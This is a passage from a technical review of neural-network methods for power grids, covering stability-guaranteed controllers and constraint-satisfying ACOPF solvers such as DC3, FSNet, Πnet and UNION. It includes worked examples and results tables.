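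The proof also assumes that the controller updates its action continuously, whereas a digital controller holds each action until the next update. In the example with no disturbance, holding u = −2x for h seconds multiplies the deviation by 2 − eʰ. With h = 0.1, the factor is 0.895 and the deviation shrinks. With h = 1.2, it is −1.32, so the state overshoots zero and ends up farther from it after every update. The researchers used steps of 0.01 to 0.05 seconds in their experiments to approximate continuous time.

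Finally, the safe set ignores the limits of the actuators, the devices that carry out the action. Suppose the actuator in the example can push with a force of at most 1.5. Then no available action meets the decay condition when |x| exceeds 0.75, and beyond |x| = 1 the worst disturbance can drive the state away permanently. Reducing the projected action to the actuator's limit would invalidate the proof.

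One remedy is to relax the decay condition. *Stability Enhancement in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Control Lyapunov Function* (2025) adds actuator limits to a similar projection and makes stability a soft constraint, allowing small violations of the Lyapunov condition but penalizing them heavily. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) instead builds the limit into the network, then verifies stability over a limited region. In simulation, its controller holds an iron ball at a chosen height. Donti's later work on heating a building projects actions onto equipment limits. In simulation, it used 4–24% less heating energy than three other controllers with similar comfort, though her slides include no stability proof for it.

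### Nonlinear models and learned Lyapunov functions

Urieli (2024), in *Non-Linear H∞ Robustness Guarantees for Neural Network Policies*, objects that the method assumes linear dynamics that do not change over time. He argues that this unnecessarily restricts the network's actions and may fail to stabilize nonlinear systems. The claim about nonlinear systems needs qualifying, because the proof covers any nonlinearity that fits within the disturbance bound, although making the bound large enough can have significant drawbacks.

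Suppose the system is x′ = x + x³ + u, with no outside disturbance. The cubic term stays below 0.5|x| only while |x| is less than about 0.71. To cover states up to |x| = 2, the bound must grow to 4|x|, and the controller must push with a force of at least 5.5|x| everywhere. At x = 0.5 that is 2.75, but a designer who used the cubic term directly would need only 0.875. Urieli proposes using the nonlinear terms directly for systems whose dynamics a polynomial can approximate, with a nonlinear form of H∞ control that has an adjustable trade-off between robustness and average performance. The paper presents the theory, and experiments are still under way.

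A second restriction is that Donti and colleagues fix a quadratic V before training. An action that makes this V rise may still be safe by another measure. In *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates*, Pauli and Barreau (2026) train V together with the controller. They use a type of network that is zero at equilibrium and positive elsewhere by construction, so training only has to make V decrease. They prove stability close to equilibrium, but proving it from every starting point requires verifying a further condition after training.

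In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) verify controllers in this way without the continuous-time assumption, because their controllers act in discrete steps. They divide the states into cells and use mixed-integer programming to check that V falls throughout each one. They demonstrated this on a pendulum and a path-tracking problem. The check leaves out a small area around the equilibrium, where V falls too slowly to verify numerically, so it shows that the system gets close to equilibrium but not that it converges. Such checks have become a standard test for verification software, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark on the stability of quadrotor controllers.

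### Frequency control in a simulated microgrid

*Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (Kamal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to Donti's microgrid experiment. Its controller makes wind turbines release extra power when frequency drops. An optimizer, given the size of each disturbance, first computes the least support that keeps frequency above a limit. A network then learns to imitate the optimizer from local measurements, without the disturbance size as an input. A linear controller could not do this for disturbances of different sizes.

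Kamal and colleagues constrain the network's weights during training so that a quadratic Lyapunov function exists for the whole controller, which removes the need to project each action while the controller is running. They tested the controller in a detailed nonlinear simulation with two diesel generators and three wind turbines. After a sudden power shortfall of 0.75 megawatts, the frequency fell to about 59.35 hertz without the controller and to about 59.5 hertz, the safety limit, with it.

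The proof shows that the model returns to equilibrium but, despite the paper's title, does not cover the frequency limit. The stability condition applies to a linear model with four state variables and contains no disturbance, so it does not show how far the frequency drops before recovering. In some runs on that simplified model, the frequency fell slightly below the limit because the network imitated the optimizer imperfectly. Kamal and colleagues suggest training with a stricter limit to leave room for such errors.

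## DC3 and its successors: fast solutions that respect grid physics

The stable controllers choose actions from a safe set. In the simplest case, the set has a flat boundary, so a short formula can project any action onto the set. ACOPF has no such formula, because its feasible settings lie on a curved surface defined by the physics of alternating current. Donti, Rolnick and Kolter (2021) proposed DC3 (Deep Constraint Completion and Correction), which solves the physical equations to reach this surface, then moves along it until the equipment limits hold or nearly hold.

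### The ACOPF problem

An ACOPF solution specifies the voltage at every bus and the output of every generator. Each voltage has a magnitude V and an angle. Each generator's output has a real part, which does useful work, and a reactive part, which flows back and forth in every cycle and helps to hold up the voltage. Real power must balance at every bus i:

generation − demand = Vᵢ Σⱼ Vⱼ (Gᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ)

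Here θᵢⱼ is the difference between the voltage angles at buses i and j, and the constants G and B describe how easily current flows between them. A similar equation balances reactive power. These equality constraints account for line losses. The inequality constraints keep each voltage and each generator's real and reactive output within limits. Operators must also limit the flow on each line, but Donti and colleagues left those limits out of their test problem.

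### Completion and correction

Each equality constraint normally removes one free choice, so a problem with n variables and n − m equalities has only m variables to choose. DC3 uses this in four steps:

1. The network takes in the demand and outputs m of the variables, called z.
2. In the completion step, a solver finds the remaining variables, φ(z), from the equality constraints.
3. In the correction step, a few gradient steps change z to reduce violations of the limits, and change φ along with it.
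4. During training, the program adds up the cost of the corrected output and soft penalties for any remaining violations, then adjusts the network to reduce the sum.

For a grid, z contains the voltage magnitude at every bus with a generator and the real output of every generator except one, called the reference generator. The network's last layer keeps these values within their limits. Newton's method then finds the other voltages, and direct formulas give the reference generator's real output and all the reactive outputs. Training needs no solved examples.

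Gradients pass through the completion step by implicit differentiation. If J_z and J_φ contain the derivatives of the equality constraints with respect to z and φ, the general formula becomes

dφ/dz = −J_φ⁻¹ J_z.

The correction step uses the same derivative. If v is the sum of the squared violations and ∇v is its gradient with respect to z, including z's effect on v through φ, then a step of size γ changes z by −γ∇v and φ by −γ(dφ/dz)∇v.

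Suppose generators A and B must together supply 10 units, and neither can produce more than 6. The network outputs 3 for A, and completion gives B the remaining 7, which is 1 too many. Raising A's output lowers B's equally, so dφ/dz = −1 and the gradient of v is −2. A step of size 0.25 therefore raises A by 0.5, and each further step halves the excess:

| Correction steps | A | B | Excess over B's limit | Total |
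|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 5 | 3.97 | 6.03 | 0.03 | 10 |
| 10 | 3.999 | 6.001 | 0.001 | 10 |

The total is exact throughout, while B's limit holds only approximately after any finite number of steps.

When the equality constraints are nonlinear, correction also disturbs them slightly, because each step follows a straight line. If the constraint is φ = z², a step from z = 1 to 1.1 moves φ from 1 to 1.2, but the constraint requires 1.21. *Multi-ResNets for Subspace Preconditioning in Constrained Optimization* (2026) reports "substantial equality drift" for DC3 on ACOPF, in tests where most or all cases had no feasible solution, so correction could not succeed. It also tests a variant that solves the power-flow equations again after every correction step, which removes the drift but takes more computation.

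### Why training still needs a soft penalty

Correction doesn't take cost into account and runs for a limited number of steps, so a network trained only to minimize cost could learn to produce outputs that still violate the limits after correction. Suppose B is the cheaper generator. If the network outputs 0 for A instead of 3, B starts 4 units over its limit instead of 1, and after five steps the excess is 0.125 instead of 0.03. The extra output from B lowers the cost, so training would push the network's outputs further outside the limits.

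The penalty discourages this but doesn't remove the violation. If B is cheaper by 2 per unit and the penalty is 10 times the squared excess, the loss is lowest at a final excess of 0.1. The network can reach that by outputting 0.8 for A, which makes B's initial excess 3.2, and five halvings reduce it to 0.1. A penalty without correction would lead to the same excess. Correction helps here if it runs for more steps in use than in training, since ten steps would cut the excess to 0.003. Donti and colleagues allow for this, but their experiments used the same number of steps in training and in use, ten for the synthetic problems and five for the grid.

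### Quadratic programs and ablations

The first experiment used convex quadratic programs with 100 variables, 50 linear equalities and 50 linear inequalities. Only the right-hand side of the equalities changed from case to case. On 833 test cases, DC3's solutions had an average optimality gap of 10.59%. DC3 ran 78 times as fast as qpth, a solver designed for use inside neural networks, but took 9 times as long as OSQP, a solver specialized for quadratic programs. The OSQP figure assumes a separate processor for each case. When the researchers added a sine term to the objective, which made it non-convex, the gap was 8.02% and DC3 was about 9 times as fast as IPOPT.

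They also removed parts of DC3 to see what each contributed. The table gives average objective values (lower is better) and the largest violation in each case, averaged over the test cases:

| Version | Quadratic program: objective | Equality violation | Inequality violation | 57-bus grid: objective | Equality violation | Inequality violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional solver | −15.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.81 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
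| DC3 | −13.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.82 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| No completion | −12.58 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 3.67 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Correction only in use | −1.39 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 3.82 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| No correction | −1.23 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 3.82 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| No soft penalty | −21.84 | 0.00 | 23.83 | 3.11 | 2.60 | 2.33 |

Completion and the soft penalty are clearly necessary, but the evidence for correction is weaker. On the quadratic program, training without correction made the objective much worse. However, in all eight other combinations of constraint numbers that Donti and colleagues tried, the version without correction had violations that rounded to 0.00 and an objective within 1% of full DC3's, or better. The correction step size was only 10⁻⁷, because most methods became unstable with larger steps, so correction may have moved the outputs very little.

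### The 57-bus grid

On ACOPF, DC3 came much closer to the best solution, with an average optimality gap of 0.22% on 97 of 100 test cases. On the other three, its cost was 0.30%, 1.85% and 5.51% below the solver's, which Donti and colleagues attribute to slight constraint violations.

These violations don't show up in the table because its figures are averages rounded to two decimals. If one case out of 100 had a violation of 0.4 and the rest had none, the average would be 0.004, which rounds to 0.00. A grid operator needs to know the worst case as well as the average.

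DC3 solved all the test cases in 0.089 seconds on a graphics processor (GPU), about 10 times as fast as PYPOWER, the conventional solver, which took 0.949 seconds. On an ordinary processor, DC3 took 0.906 seconds, barely less than PYPOWER. Both comparisons assume that PYPOWER has a separate processor for each case, so DC3's advantage would be larger for an operator with many cases and few processors.

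### The missing guarantee

Donti and colleagues say that correction is guaranteed to converge for linear constraints. The guarantee applies in the limit of infinitely many steps, and the steps must be small enough. In the two-generator example, a step size of 2 would make A's output jump between 3 and 7 forever. For nonlinear constraints such as those of ACOPF, they don't guarantee convergence but expect it, because training should leave the network's output close to feasible. Completion can also fail, because Newton's method may not find a solution.

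Critics therefore consider DC3 closer to soft-penalty methods than its name suggests. Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2025), in *Πnet*, describe its procedure as "akin to soft-constrained approaches, but applied during inference". Donti's later work also tries to supply the guarantee that DC3 lacks.

### FSNet

Nguyen and Donti (2025), in *FSNet*, replace completion and correction with a single repair stage. The network predicts all the variables at once. Starting from this prediction, an optimizer then minimizes

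total violation = (sum of squared equality errors) + (sum of squared inequality violations).

In the two-generator example, suppose A starts at 3 and B at 7. A gradient step of size 0.25 lowers B to 6.5 and leaves A at 3, so the total drops from 10 to 9.5. Later steps raise A, and the outputs approach 4 and 6. Unlike DC3, FSNet satisfies the equality constraint only in the limit.

The training loss is the cost of the repaired output plus a penalty on the distance between the prediction and the repaired output, which encourages predictions that need little repair. The training program differentiates through the repair steps themselves. Implicit differentiation does not work here because the conditions that define a repaired output do not contain the starting point. The program has to track only some of the steps, and in the experiments, tracking 10 out of 50 gave about the same results as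 tracking them all.

The feasibility theorem makes three assumptions:

- A feasible solution exists.
- The gradient of the total violation changes at a bounded rate, L.
- The squared length of this gradient is always at least 2μ times the total violation, for some positive μ. This is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, and it means that the optimizer cannot get stuck at an infeasible point.

Gradient descent with step size 1/L then multiplies the total violation by at most 1 − μ/L per step, so the violation shrinks exponentially.

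The last assumption can easily fail for curved constraints. Suppose y must satisfy y³ − 3y + 3 = 0, which has a solution near −2.10. Gradient descent with small steps from y = 2 stops at y = 1, where the slope of the squared error is zero but the error is still 1. Nguyen and Donti do not prove that this assumption holds for ACOPF. Their theorem covers plain gradient descent, but their experiments used L-BFGS, a faster method that sets its step sizes automatically. They report that FSNet performed well even on problems that violate the assumptions, and leave the theory for such problems to future work.

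A separate theorem shows that training approaches a point where the loss has zero slope, but the network at that point need not be the best one. A third shows that the output can be optimal, but it assumes that the network finds a global minimum of the loss, an assumption the authors call "rather stringent".

They compared FSNet with DC3 on three kinds of convex problem with 100 variables. The table shows averages over 2,000 test cases, with violations summed over all constraints:

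| Constraints | Method | Equality violation | Inequality violation | Optimality gap | Time for all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | FSNet | 0.00013 | 0.000002 | 0.015% | 0.12 s |
| | DC3 | under 10⁻¹² | 0.133 | −0.035% | 0.06 s |
| Quadratic | FSNet | 0.00012 | 0.000001 | 0.035% | 0.45 s |
| | DC3 | under 10⁻¹² | 0.120 | −0.018% | 0.16 s |
| Second-order cone | FSNet | 0.00013 | under 10⁻⁷ | 0.159% | 0.30 s |
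| | DC3 | under 10⁻¹² | 0.029 | 0.053% | 0.11 s |

DC3's small or negative optimality gaps mean little, because its solutions broke the inequality constraints. Conventional solvers took between 3.8 and 332 seconds. FSNet's speed advantage over them depends partly on solving many cases at once. When it solved cases one at a time, it was slower than OSQP on the problems with linear constraints.

DC3 did worse partly because the comparison kept its original step size of 10⁻⁷. On the second-order cone problem, raising the number of correction steps from 10 to 5,000 only cut the inequality violation from 0.024 to 0.010, and took 48 seconds. But with 10 steps of size 10⁻³, the violation rounded to 0.000 and the optimality gap was 0.130%, slightly better than FSNet's. DC3 diverged with steps of 10⁻². FSNet's practical advantage is that the same settings worked on every problem.

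Nguyen and Donti omitted DC3 from their comparison on problems with non-convex constraints because it sometimes diverged. They attribute the divergence to Newton's method in the completion step, although the equalities they list for these problems are linear and don't require it. FSNet kept constraint violations near zero, and on two of the three smooth non-convex problems it found lower average objective values than IPOPT, which can stop at a local optimum.

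### Exact projection for convex constraints

Πnet (also written Pinet), from ETH Zürich, projects the network's output onto the nearest feasible point. For outputs of 3 and 7, that point is 4 and 6. The algorithm alternates between satisfying the equalities and satisfying the inequalities. Its output comes from the equality step, so linear equalities hold exactly even if it stops early, while the inequalities hold in the limit. The algorithm is guaranteed to converge if the constraints are convex and some point satisfies all the inequalities with room to spare.

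Grontas and colleagues tested Πnet on DC3's own synthetic problem with the non-convex objective. They counted a case as solved if the solution violated no constraint by more than 0.001 and its objective value was within 5% of the solver's. Πnet solved the vast majority of cases after 50 passes through the training data, compared with DC3's usual 1,000. On a larger version with 1,000 variables, DC3's training diverged until the researchers reduced its correction step to 10⁻⁸, and even then its constraint violations and objective values were too high to be useful. DC3 was slightly faster than Πnet once trained.

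DC3 is guaranteed to converge in the limit when the constraints are linear, but these results show that it can still be far from convergence after ten steps. Πnet cannot solve ACOPF because it requires convex constraints.

### Larger grids and changing layouts

FSNet's experiments do not include a power grid, so the evidence on ACOPF comes from other groups. In *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF*, Chen, Knueven and Jones (2026) tested a DC3-style method that completes the network's output with a power-flow solver and penalizes violated limits. The method worked well on a 118-bus grid, with a gap of 0.11% and only minor violations. On a 9,241-bus grid, training failed because the power-flow solver could not find a solution for the untrained network's outputs. Training succeeded only after the researchers started the network from voltages in solved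 ACOPF cases. Even then, the worst violation of a generator's real-power limit averaged 335 megawatts.

Chen and colleagues' method starts from the solution of the simpler DC problem, and the network learns how to correct it. An optimizer then finds a nearby, low-cost point that satisfies every ACOPF constraint. *Unsupervised Learning for AC Optimal Power Flow with Fast Physics-Aware Layer* describes a similar repair block in an earlier system, FRM-Net. On the large grid, Chen and colleagues' method gave strictly feasible solutions with a gap of 0.07%, but ran only 1.6 times as fast as IPOPT. When a power-flow solver replaced the optimizer after training, the method ran 40 times as fast but lost strict feasibility. The gap rose to 0.60%, and the worst violation of a reactive-power limit averaged 66 megavars.

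Real grids also change their layout when lines or generators go out of service. The DC3 network in the 57-bus experiment received only the demand as input, so it could not respond to such changes. Chen and colleagues handle a line outage by removing the line from the DC problem and the power-flow equations. Violations hardly changed across hundreds of single-line outages on the large grid. They excluded more than a tenth of the outages they sampled because the DC problem had no solution or the power-flow equations were numerically unstable.

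In *UNION*, Park, Song and colleagues (2026) trained one network on seven grids with 57 to 4,601 buses, including South Korea's transmission grid. The network takes the grid's current layout as input and outputs generator settings, and a power-flow solver then computes the remaining values, as in DC3. A separate restoration stage replaces DC3's correction. It shifts power between generators, adjusts voltages and solves the power-flow equations again, keeping a change only if the violations shrink enough or disappear.

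Before restoration, UNION's outputs satisfied 99.73% of individual constraints on average, but only 27.24% of cases satisfied all of them. On four of the five largest grids, no case did. After restoration, 99.56% of cases were fully feasible, with an average gap of 1.23%. The whole process took about 0.11 seconds per case on the three largest grids, which was 5 to 11 times as fast as a conventional solver running on a GPU.

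Without further training, UNION also produced feasible solutions for every tested outage on two of the largest grids. On the 118-bus grid, restoration produced feasible solutions in only 70.07% of cases with a lost generator. Two other networks had exactly the same success rate with the same restoration stage, which suggests that the restoration or the grid itself limited the result.

The most realistic test used 116 hourly snapshots of the Korean grid over five days, as generators and lines went in and out of service. With no retraining, the power-flow solver found a solution in 92.24% of the snapshots, and 72.9% of those solutions were feasible after restoration. Park and colleagues then retrained the network for up to a minute before each snapshot. With retraining, the solver found a solution every time, and 82.8% of the solutions were feasible after restoration. The rest broke at least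 one limit, mostly on voltages at remote buses that the generators could barely influence.
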